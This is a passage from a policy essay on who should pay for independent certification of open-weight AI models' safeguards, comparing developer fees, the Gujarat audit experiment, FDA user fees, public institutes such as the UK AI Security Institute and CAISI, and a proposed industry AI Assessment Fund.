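Fees also grow with the demand for testing. At about $370,000 per campaign, testing all 28 or so model families that developers release in a year would cost about $10 million for one risk domain. If developers released 40 families instead, a fixed grant of $10 million would leave 13 of them untested, while fees would bring in the nearly $15 million needed to test all 40. Large companies could afford the fee. For gpt-oss, a $370,000 campaign would have added about 9% to the estimated computing cost of the original training run.

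### When the developer also picks the tester

Problems arise when the company being audited both pays the auditor and chooses it, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

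A certifier gains from being lenient if

r × V > q × L,

where V is the profit from the client's future work, r is how much a pass raises the chance of getting that work, q is the chance that somebody exposes the weak test, and L is what exposure would cost the certifier. Suppose a developer buys four campaigns a year at $370,000 each, and the certifier makes a 20% profit, or about $300,000 in all. If a pass raises the chance of keeping this client by half, leniency is worth $150,000 a year. If exposure would cost the certifier $1 million, leniency pays unless the chance of exposure is above 15%.

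Tests of tamper resistance are unusually easy to slant. The certifier can use fewer random seeds, spend less on training data or stop searching for stronger attacks once the results look reassuring, and still report its results accurately. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business can drift, consciously or not, towards results that please the client.

### The Gujarat experiment

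The most useful evidence on how to fix this comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly audits, and each plant has hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

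But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some required measurements. A low price could be a warning sign in AI certification too. If a developer can buy a standard certificate for $40,000, the certifier probably hasn't run a standard campaign.

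Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
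- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

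To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

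The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better auditors signing up for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over a limit but usually issued a closure warning or cut off the utilities of those at more than ten times the limit. Similarly, an honest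 AI certificate would change what developers do only if it had consequences, such as a delayed release.

### What carries over to AI

The researchers introduced the four reforms together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the payment rule. They doubt that higher pay alone would have helped much, because without back-checks auditors could have just taken the money. Paying from a central pool would also have done little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The bonuses probably did help. When they began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other plants, though the researchers did not randomise the bonuses.

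The researchers had also raised the money in the pool themselves. Plants under the new rules therefore neither chose their auditor nor paid for the audit, so the experiment did not test a fee that companies pay to have an auditor assigned to them. Such a fee would probably work about as well, provided the company could not withhold it. Whoever provides the money, random assignment brings r in the inequality above close to zero, back-checks raise q, and a fee that leaves some profit raises L because the auditor has more to lose.

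Back-checks are harder to use for tamper resistance than for water pollution. An engineer can return to the same pipe with the same equipment and measure how dirty the water is, but no instrument measures tamper resistance. If a second team breaks a model that the first team passed, the first team may have been careless or just unlucky. If the second team also fails to break it, both may have missed the same attack.

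Repeating the whole campaign for one certificate in five would add an average of $74,000 to the cost of each certificate. Repeating only the ten best attacks would cost perhaps $22,000 to $69,000 each time, but this smaller check would only catch a certifier who had invented results, not one who had hardly searched for attacks.

A better check might be for an administrator to build a model whose safeguard fails against one particular attack, send it to the certifier as an ordinary job, and see whether the certifier finds the weakness. Kalkar and colleagues recommend mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work. Because the administrator would already know the right answer, it could measure the certifier's accuracy and pay bonuses based on it. But each test would cost as much as a full campaign, and the certifier's engineers might recognise the decoy.

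Releasing a model's weights provides a check on its certifier at no extra cost, because any researcher can then attack the model and publish the result. This makes it more likely that someone will expose a lenient certifier, but only after the release.

### How AI evaluators get paid now

AI evaluators get most of their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. The mix varies by organisation. METR, for example, said on its website in 2025 that it ran on donations and took no funding from AI companies, though it used free computing credits.

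The companies still decide whether most of this testing happens. In their safety policies, Anthropic promises outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them when they are "available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 25% for having outsiders replicate its tests. That developer offered outside stress tests of its safeguards only when it judged that a deployment warranted them.

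In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. Anthropic then arranged with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues note that disputes have already arisen over what such evaluators may publish.

New laws don't necessarily change who chooses the auditor. From 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer hires the auditor. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat, although a large AI company and its auditor will probably attract more public attention than a textile plant.

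Evaluators have started to write their own rules. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and SecureBio, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues single out its rule that evaluators must stand aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company being tested. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who owns no shares and works for an organisation that gets half its income from one developer. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* addresses this dependence more directly, proposing that no evaluation organisation should rely on a single funder or give AI companies seats on its board.

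Disclosure would be even cheaper. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for audit reports that covers how the evaluator was selected and paid, and what conflicts of interest it has. Readers could then at least see whether, for example, a certifier had passed nine models in a row for its largest customer.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the evaluator still needs access to the model. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their conclusions to avoid losing access to a developer's future models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on the whole arrangement, including who controls the funding, computing, data and model access. For open-weight models, the pressure to protect access ends at release, when everyone gets the weights. But a certificate is most useful before release, while the developer still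 controls access.

### Alternatives to direct payment

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment for auditors: insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries, industry-wide levies and mixtures of these. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, for example, proposes an industry fund called the AI Assessment Fund. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both should care more about an accurate answer than about satisfying the client. But they don't recommend a specific payment model and call for more research, since there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

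Insurers look less promising as a source of payment for certifying open-weight models than for certifying closed ones. An insurer wants an accurate test because it pays for the harm it covers, but it pays only up to the policy's limit, and a successful biological attack could cost far more than any policy would cover. It may also be hard to hold a developer liable for what a stranger did with a modified copy of its model. If the developer is unlikely to pay for the harm, its insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough test.

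### Letting someone else choose

A developer can pay for a test without choosing who carries it out. Other industries and current proposals divide the two roles in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| "Skilled person" reviews of UK financial firms | The firm | The firm or the regulator |
| Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues | AI companies, through compulsory fees | A separate administrator |
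| US drug approval | The drug company | Nobody, because the regulator's own staff do the review |

Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, the administrator would invite bids from qualified evaluators and rule out any whose skills, staff or security fell short before comparing prices. Where several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right expertise, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators also could not sell advice on fixing problems to the companies they test, so a certifier of safeguards could not also design them.

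Assignment works best when there are many evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. So few teams are qualified to run biology campaigns that an administrator might often assign the team the developer would have hired anyway. Assignment would still help, because the team would no longer owe the job to the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would probably suit certifiers too, since they may spend days getting a large new model to run.

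The administrator also has to set the price. Kalkar and colleagues suggest bands based on the expected workload, which for fine-tuning tests might mean one fee for an automated screen, another for a standard campaign and a third for a worst-case campaign. A published schedule stops developers from bargaining for a cheaper and weaker test, but a certifier paid a flat $370,000 has an incentive to run fewer attacks and keep more of the money.

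Kalkar and colleagues would deal with this by paying the evaluator in stages, and only if it had followed a plan approved in advance. For a fine-tuning campaign, the plan could fix the number of attacks, settings and random seeds. The evaluator would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. But a certifier paid by the stage would earn less if the model failed in the first week, so it might delay the attack most likely to break the model. An administrator could avoid much of this problem by hiring one certifier to run the cheap automated screen, which catches most fragile models, and another to run the full campaign.

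A developer might also abandon a test that was going badly and apply again later, hoping for an easier evaluator. Charging the full fee upfront would make this expensive, and a public register of every test started would reveal it.

### Paying a regulator: the FDA's user fees

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies fees that fund its review of their products. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly seven times the highest estimate for a standard fine-tuning campaign. The company pays when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides, and it can't seek approval from a more lenient US regulator instead.

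Congress introduced the fees after years of complaints about slow reviews. In return for the money, the agency accepted targets for review speed. It now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. The fees paid for many more reviewers, and decisions became much faster.

Critics say the agency has come to depend on the industry it regulates. Fees now provide about two-thirds of the budget for its work on human drugs. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the fees and targets with drug companies. The industry as a whole has a say in how the agency works, although no single company can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

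The deadlines may also do harm. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. An AI certifier would have even more reason to worry, because it can always try another attack. If it promises a decision in 12 weeks, a developer whose model survives until week 12 gets the certificate, even if the certifier still has a promising attack to try.

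The FDA's fee pays for the agency to review the evidence, while the drug company designs and pays for the clinical trials that produce it. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that attacks its own model and pays a regulator to review its methods. That would be far cheaper than an independent attack campaign. But the FDA can demand the underlying data, inspect trial sites and refuse approval. OpenAI's outside reviewers had none of these powers when they commented on the gpt-oss tests. If the regulator lacked them too, the fee would mostly buy a second opinion on work that the developer controlled.

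### What if the model earns nothing?

A drug company can recover a $4.3 million fee from sales, usually under a patent that keeps competitors out for years. A developer that releases open weights gives the product away. If it also sells a hosted version, it can treat the fee as a business expense, but rival hosts can sell the same model without paying for the certificate.

A university lab may have no income from its model, in which case a fee based on revenue would be zero. A fee based on the certifier's work could cost more than the rest of the project. At October 2026 prices, the computing to train a model the size of those in Deep Ignorance costs about $43,000 to $55,000, and a standard campaign would cost three to 15 times as much.

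The argument that whoever creates a risk should pay for it still applies, because a free model can do as much harm as an expensive one. But a lab that gives its model away earns nothing from the public benefit, so if it has to cover the full cost of checking the risk, it may give up on releases that would have done more good than harm. If certification is voluntary, it will probably release the model without a certificate. Waiving the fee, as the FDA does for some small companies, spares the lab the cost but leaves the certifier to find the money elsewhere.

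The conflict of interest is smaller when a lab releases only one model every three years, because the certifier gains little future work by pleasing it. The companies that can most easily afford the fees are also the ones whose repeat business is most likely to influence the result.

Another option is to charge the businesses that make money from the free model, such as hosting companies or the customers in high-stakes industries that Brundage and colleagues mention. Together they could well afford it. But every copy of the weights is identical, so a certificate that one host pays for is just as useful to its competitors. Each host would rather wait for another to pay, and probably none would pay without some way of making them share the cost.

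## Should taxpayers or a shared industry pool pay?

Hosting companies would each wait for another to pay for testing because a published result is a public good. Any number of companies can use it, and those who didn't pay can't easily be excluded. Rival developers and police forces also benefit, as do members of the public who will never hear of the model but might suffer if someone misused it.

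A public good is worth its price if

v₁ + v₂ + ... + vₙ > C,

where each v is what the result is worth to one beneficiary and C is the cost. Suppose 5,000 companies build products on a model, and a reliable test of its dangers is worth $200 to each. Together they would gain $1 million from a standard campaign that costs about $370,000, yet none of them would pay more than $200 for it. A government can solve this problem by taxing everybody. Companies can also solve it by agreeing to share the cost, if they can stop one another from backing out.

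### What public money would have to cover

A national programme could test the most capable of the 28 or so open-weight model families a year harder than the rest. It could run an automated screen on every family, worst-case campaigns on the three closest to the frontier, and standard campaigns in both biology and hacking on the ten that looked most capable after those three. At mid-range prices, the screens would cost $0.6 million, the worst-case campaigns $11.6 million and the standard campaigns $7.4 million, or about $20 million a year in total. The work would occupy roughly 30 people full-time. The numbers ten and three are guesses, and each extra worst-case campaign would add nearly $4 million.

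Governments also have people with security clearances. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that private companies struggle to work with classified material on a large scale and cannot access the most sensitive material in some fields at all. A campaign that tested for knowledge of nuclear weapons would soon run into these limits. But the paper also warns against overstating the need for clearances. Scientists without them can write the many biology tests that cover ordinary laboratory skills, such as working out why a procedure failed. Private evaluators could therefore do most of a standard campaign even if taxpayers paid for it.

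### How many public staff?

Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in nine high-risk fields, eight in the US and one in the EU. They scored each field on how severe and uncertain the possible harm was, how costly companies' claims were to check, and how sensitive the information was. Officials tended to do more of the auditing themselves where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, the US regulator writes the rules, collects evidence and judges it. For radio devices, where a failure does less harm, private laboratories do the testing and officials mainly check the laboratories.

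They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in test attacks that require access to a model's internals, such as fine-tuning campaigns, while private firms could run benchmarks and audit companies' management under public oversight. But this reasoning only partly applies to open-weight models, because part of the case for public testers is that a closed model's internals are secret, and anyone can have the weights after an open release. A public body would mainly have to protect the attack data and the modified models, which are still sensitive.

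To estimate how many staff a government would need, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public auditors in each field by the industry's revenue. They then applied the ratio to the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

| What officials audit | Public audit staff | Same ratio applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
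| Cybersecurity of power grids | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues think AI most resembles fields with heavy public involvement, so they expect a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU to need hundreds of public auditors.

They call this a first, simplistic estimate and acknowledge that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how much auditing it needs. AI revenue has grown several-fold since 2024. If it reached $250 billion, the aviation ratio would imply 6,000 to 9,000 public auditors, even if developers released no more models than before. The nuclear figure is especially uncertain because it comes from dividing 36 staff by a market of about half a billion dollars. A modest error in that market size would add or remove hundreds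 of AI auditors.

The study also describes how governments audit but doesn't measure how well those audits work. Nine cases can't show that public auditing makes an industry safer. The US aviation regulator had one of the largest staffs in the comparison, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

A second estimate in the same paper is more useful here because it is based on the amount of work required. Stein and colleagues expect that, where the risk is high, expert attacks on one model will take 10 to 100 people working for a month, or about 43 to 430 person-weeks. A large standard campaign is budgeted at 48 person-weeks and the largest worst-case campaign at 304, so both fall within that range. The estimate is also a judgement, but other people made it for other purposes, which suggests that the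 campaign budgets are at least the right order of magnitude.

The figure of 30 people for the $20 million programme is consistent with Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds, because their estimate also includes everyone needed to audit closed models and companies' security and management. Certifying open-weight models would be a small part of that work.

### What the British and American institutes have

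The UK could afford such a programme now. The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million (about $89 million) per financial year, and the $20 million programme would take a little under a quarter of that. The institute also lists more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, the new money would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60%.

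The American institute, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its current budget and headcount are harder to determine. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million, half of what the programme would cost each year, to establish the institute under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute.

CAISI also has no law establishing it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the institute into law and authorise funding for it. An authorisation permits spending, but the money comes from a separate appropriations act, normally passed every year. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the Senate's version for the fiscal year that began on 1 October was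 still a committee draft on 12 November.

Three larger proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would each create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, the news site Transformer reported in December 2026. None of them is law, and a new regulator would face the same yearly uncertainty over funding unless Congress also let it collect fees, as the FDA does.

### What they did for Kimi K3

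Taxpayers already fund some testing of open-weight models, such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, so they needed at most a week.

Kimi K3 was tested on 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Its task was to turn each flaw into a working attack. It scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

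Kimi K3 also completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The institutes concluded that someone who already had a foothold in a small, poorly defended network could direct the model to attack it on its own. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

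This information is valuable to companies deciding whether to use Kimi K3 or how to defend against it, and none of them had to pay for it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, is very unlikely to have paid a British or American fee. But in February 2025 the UK government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament (2025).

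The assessment fell far short of a certification campaign, though. It covered only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few tests. The published methods include no fine-tuning, which usually requires the weights or the developer's help. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that evaluators of a model that will be released openly need the same access as the people who might later misuse it. The institutes could have bought or borrowed processors and run a full campaign after 27 July, but that would have been too late to delay the release.

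The testers also could not have stopped the release if they had found something alarming. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in the country's rules. It notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models. More money would allow deeper tests, but getting the weights to the testers on time would require a law.

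### Hiring, politics and subsidy

A public body might also have trouble recruiting. Stein and colleagues cite salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers in 2024, and the reinforcement-learning specialists needed for a worst-case campaign can probably earn far more at an AI company. Thurnherr and colleagues say governments are slow to build skills in new fields, partly because officials are cautious with taxpayers' money. The body could keep a list of approved outside experts, with contracts already agreed, and call on them when a model arrives. This would suit open-weight releases, which tend to come in bursts and at short notice.

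Political support can change before a certificate expires. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when their governments renamed them and shifted their priorities towards security. A new minister or a tight budget might end unglamorous work such as retesting old models. Paying for two years of retests when a model is first certified would protect that work better than relying on a later budget.

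Governments have conflicts of interest too. The British package that gave the AI Security Institute its extra £120 million also put £60 million into a fund that invests directly in UK AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new public biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. These arrangements don't show that the institute would be lenient. But a government that owns shares in a developer or relies on its gifts stands to lose if the developer's model does badly in a test, so a public certifier would need protection from ministers as well as from companies.

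Taxpayers might also object to paying for rich companies' safety work, though some already pay for it. In a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK's AI minister said that the institute's tests had identified many vulnerabilities in AI models. Finding these flaws protects the public, but it also saves developers some of the cost of looking for them. Large developers can afford a standard campaign, so public funding needs a justification other than their inability to pay.

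The better reason for taxpayer funding is independence, but a government can have that without subsidizing developers. It can choose the tester, pay the bill and charge the developer afterwards. Stein and colleagues recommend combining public budgets and industry fees to fund public institutes and outside auditors. Public money would then pay for testing models that fees can't cover because their developers are abroad, bankrupt or unwilling to cooperate.

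### The AI Assessment Fund

Companies could avoid the wait for a new tax by setting up a pool themselves. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed one, the AI Assessment Fund, in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Leading AI companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, most of which goes to data centres and chips. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

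Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, because these companies' capital spending ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion. The arithmetic is right. At 0.05%, $19 billion yields $9.5 million and $100 billion yields $50 million. These sums would buy:

| One company's contribution | Standard campaigns | Or worst-case campaigns |
|---|---|---|
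| $9.5 million | 14 to 59 | 1 to 7 |
| $50 million | 78 to 312 | 7 to 38 |

The smaller contribution would nearly pay for one mid-priced campaign for each of the year's 28 open-weight model families. The contribution from a single company with $40 billion in capital spending would pay for the entire $20 million programme.

Suppose five companies joined, with capital spending of $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $30 billion and $19 billion. The fund would collect about $145 million a year, enough to pay for around 390 standard campaigns. Running them would take about 290 people working full-time, but Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people in the world did outside safety assessments of any kind. The fund would therefore run out of qualified testers long before it ran out of money. It would do better to spend a good part of its first few years' income on training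 people and building shared test software, or to charge a lower rate at first.

The fund would also have to pay for assessments of closed models, so open-weight campaigns would get only a share. But even a tenth of $145 million would cover 39 open-weight campaigns.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents all its processors has little capital spending and would contribute almost nothing, while the cloud company that owns the processors would pay for both. The $19 billion to $100 billion range also seems to describe whole companies' spending, so if only half of it went on general-purpose AI, the contributions would halve. Capital spending rises and falls with investors' confidence, so the fund might shrink in a bad year while all the models it had already certified still needed retesting. A charge on computing used for AI, whether owned or rented, would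 be fairer, and a reserve of one or two years of the fund's spending would smooth out the bad years.

### What the AI Safety Fund does and doesn't prove

A small industry pool already exists. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which set up the AI Safety Fund that year with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the forum expand the fund to provide the first money for their proposal.

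The AI Safety Fund shows that fierce competitors can pool money and let someone else distribute it, but not that they would do the same for certification. The fund pays for research, which seldom threatens a contributor's next product, and the companies chose how much to give. Its initial $10 million would have paid for about 27 standard campaigns once, whereas Koivula and Tlaie want up to five times that amount from a single company, apparently every year.

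A government can also host a pool. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Microsoft contributed too, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This fund also pays for research. If the same money paid the institute to test OpenAI's models, the public would reasonably want to know whether OpenAI could withdraw the money after a bad result.

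### Could insurers pay?

Koivula and Tlaie open with a case where sharing the cost worked. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed a person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie hope that AI insurers might likewise give large discounts to companies that pass credible tests.

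An insurer gains from paying for a test if

(p₀ − p₁) × M > C,

where p₀ is the yearly chance of a claim without the test, p₁ is the chance with it, M is the payout and C is the cost of the test. With a $100 million payout and a $370,000 campaign, the test has to lower the chance of a claim by at least 0.37 percentage points. If the chance was only 0.2% to begin with, no test could be worth the price to the insurer.

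Boilers suited insurance much better than AI does. There were thousands of similar ones, they failed often enough to produce statistics, and each explosion mostly damaged the owner's property. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that harm from AI could be far less local, and say that insurers' incentives would depend on robust liability laws. Even with such laws, insurers are more likely to require a certificate for cover than to fund a thorough search for attacks.

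### Free riders

The brewery story also shows why a voluntary AI pool might fail. Factory owners who joined the association got inspections that made their own premises safer, so they had a selfish reason to keep paying. AI developers would have less reason to pay, because they would get much of the pool's benefit either way.

If ten developers each put $1 million a year into a fund for safeguard tests, and the tests prevent scandals that would have cost each developer $2 million, the group spends $10 million to avoid $20 million in losses. A developer that refuses to pay shrinks the fund by a tenth, so it saves $1 million and loses about $200,000 in protection. All ten developers have the same incentive, and if they all refuse to pay, the fund will have no money.

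Conditional pledges would help at the start. Each company could promise to pay only if, say, seven others did, so nobody would fear being the only contributor. The pledges wouldn't stop a company from leaving later, or the last two from never joining.

The fund could instead certify only its members' models and withdraw the certificate from any member that stopped paying. Customers such as banks and government departments might then demand the certificate, which would give developers a commercial reason to join. But the developers most likely to stay out are those who don't care about certificates, and their models may be the ones that most need testing. The fund would still have to test some nonmembers' models and publish the results, at its members' expense.

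A law requiring every large developer to contribute would solve most of the problem. It would also make the pool very close to a tax, except that an independent administrator would spend the money.

### Paying to test a rival

Companies that mainly sell closed models might contribute the most to a shared industry pool, and would then be paying to certify free alternatives to their own products. A company that loses customers to a downloadable model has no commercial reason to help certify that model, and might welcome a standard too strict for any open-weight model to meet.

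Developers of closed models have some interest in good tests of open ones. If somebody used an open model in a serious attack, lawmakers would probably tighten the rules for everybody. Some of these developers, such as OpenAI and Google, also release open weights, and someone may steal the weights of their closed models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest evaluating some closed models as if their developers planned to release them openly. If the fund did this, contributors would face the same attacks and pass marks as their open rivals, which should make them less likely to demand impossible standards.

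The administrator would still have to decide how much to spend on each model, and contributors could try to influence those decisions. An extra $300,000 spent on attacking a rival's model makes that model more likely to fail certification. The fund could set spending by a published rule based only on each model's abilities, and apply it to open and closed models alike.

### Developers who stay outside

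The absence of foreign developers would be a more serious gap. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that some 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A pool of American companies would therefore collect nothing from the developers of many of the models people use. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have little reason to join a fund that their American rivals started and might still dominate.

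The industry fund could test Chinese developers' models without permission once the weights were released, but a developer could dismiss a bad result as an attack by competitors. A public institute's result might also be distrusted in Beijing, but it would not come from companies that profit directly when a Chinese model fails.

Governments could fund these tests by charging the cloud companies that host the models. American and European hosts earn money from Chinese models, and their governments can tax the hosts wherever the developer is based. The charge would miss companies that run the models on their own machines, but it would cover much of the commercial use. It would also stop hosts from waiting for one another to pay.

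### Control and competition law

A shared pool can depend on its largest contributor much as a certifier depends on its largest client. In the example with five companies, the biggest would provide $50 million of the $145 million, or just over a third. If it threatened to leave, the administrator would have to consider laying off a third of the testers. The administrator would understand the risk of publishing a test result that embarrassed the company, even if no one mentioned a particular result.

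Contributors could commit their money for five years, with no right to take it back, and hold only a minority of seats on the board. Capping any one company's share would also help, though it would reduce the fund's income. In the example, limiting the biggest company to the $40 million that the second-biggest pays would still leave its share at about 30%. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

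Competition law limits how far companies can cooperate. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in a competition case about boiler safety. A small company, Hydrolevel, had begun selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor, who sat on the society's boiler committee, helped arrange a letter on the society's behalf suggesting that such devices were unsafe. The competitor's salespeople then used the letter to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

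An AI fund would run a similar risk if employees of a closed-model company helped decide whether a competitor's free model had failed. Koivula and Tlaie see an independent nonprofit as part of the solution. The fund should also prevent contributors from seeing individual results or information about one another's unreleased models, and let developers appeal a failure.

The antitrust risk of a shared pool depends as much on what the companies agree to do as on who runs the fund. An agreement to pay for tests and publish the results should be fairly easy to defend, because it gives customers more information and leaves every developer free to compete. It would be much riskier for members to agree not to release or host uncertified models, since that could keep competitors out of the market. A voluntary pool may therefore be able to fund certification but not require it. Legislators could give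 the companies an antitrust exemption or impose the requirement themselves.

### Dividing the bill

Legislators could combine a public budget with a shared industry pool. A public institute could run the three worst-case campaigns, which involve the most hazardous data and the models whose release matters most, for about $11.6 million a year, roughly 13% of the UK institute's £66 million. An independent administrator could assign the screens and the standard campaigns to private certifiers and pay for them with a compulsory levy.

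The levy would then need to raise $8 million a year. For the five companies in the example, that is less than 0.003% of their capital spending, around an eighteenth of the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggest. Doubling the levy would cover retests and the training of new evaluators, and would still cost the largest company under $6 million a year.

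## What would certification mean for AI2, EleutherAI and other noncommercial releasers?

A rule requiring a certificate for every open-weight model would apply to the nonprofits and universities that give their models away, while a levy on large AI companies would not. The best-known American example is the Allen Institute for AI (AI2, or "Ai2" in its own publications), which makes the Olmo family of language models. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in Seattle in 2014.

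EleutherAI started in 2020 as a chat group for people who wanted to build an open copy of OpenAI's GPT-3. It is now a nonprofit institute with 15 full- and part-time staff, and people have downloaded its models over 100 million times, according to EleutherAI. Researchers use its Pythia models, released in 2023, to study how language models learn. It also led the Deep Ignorance experiments on filtered training data. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

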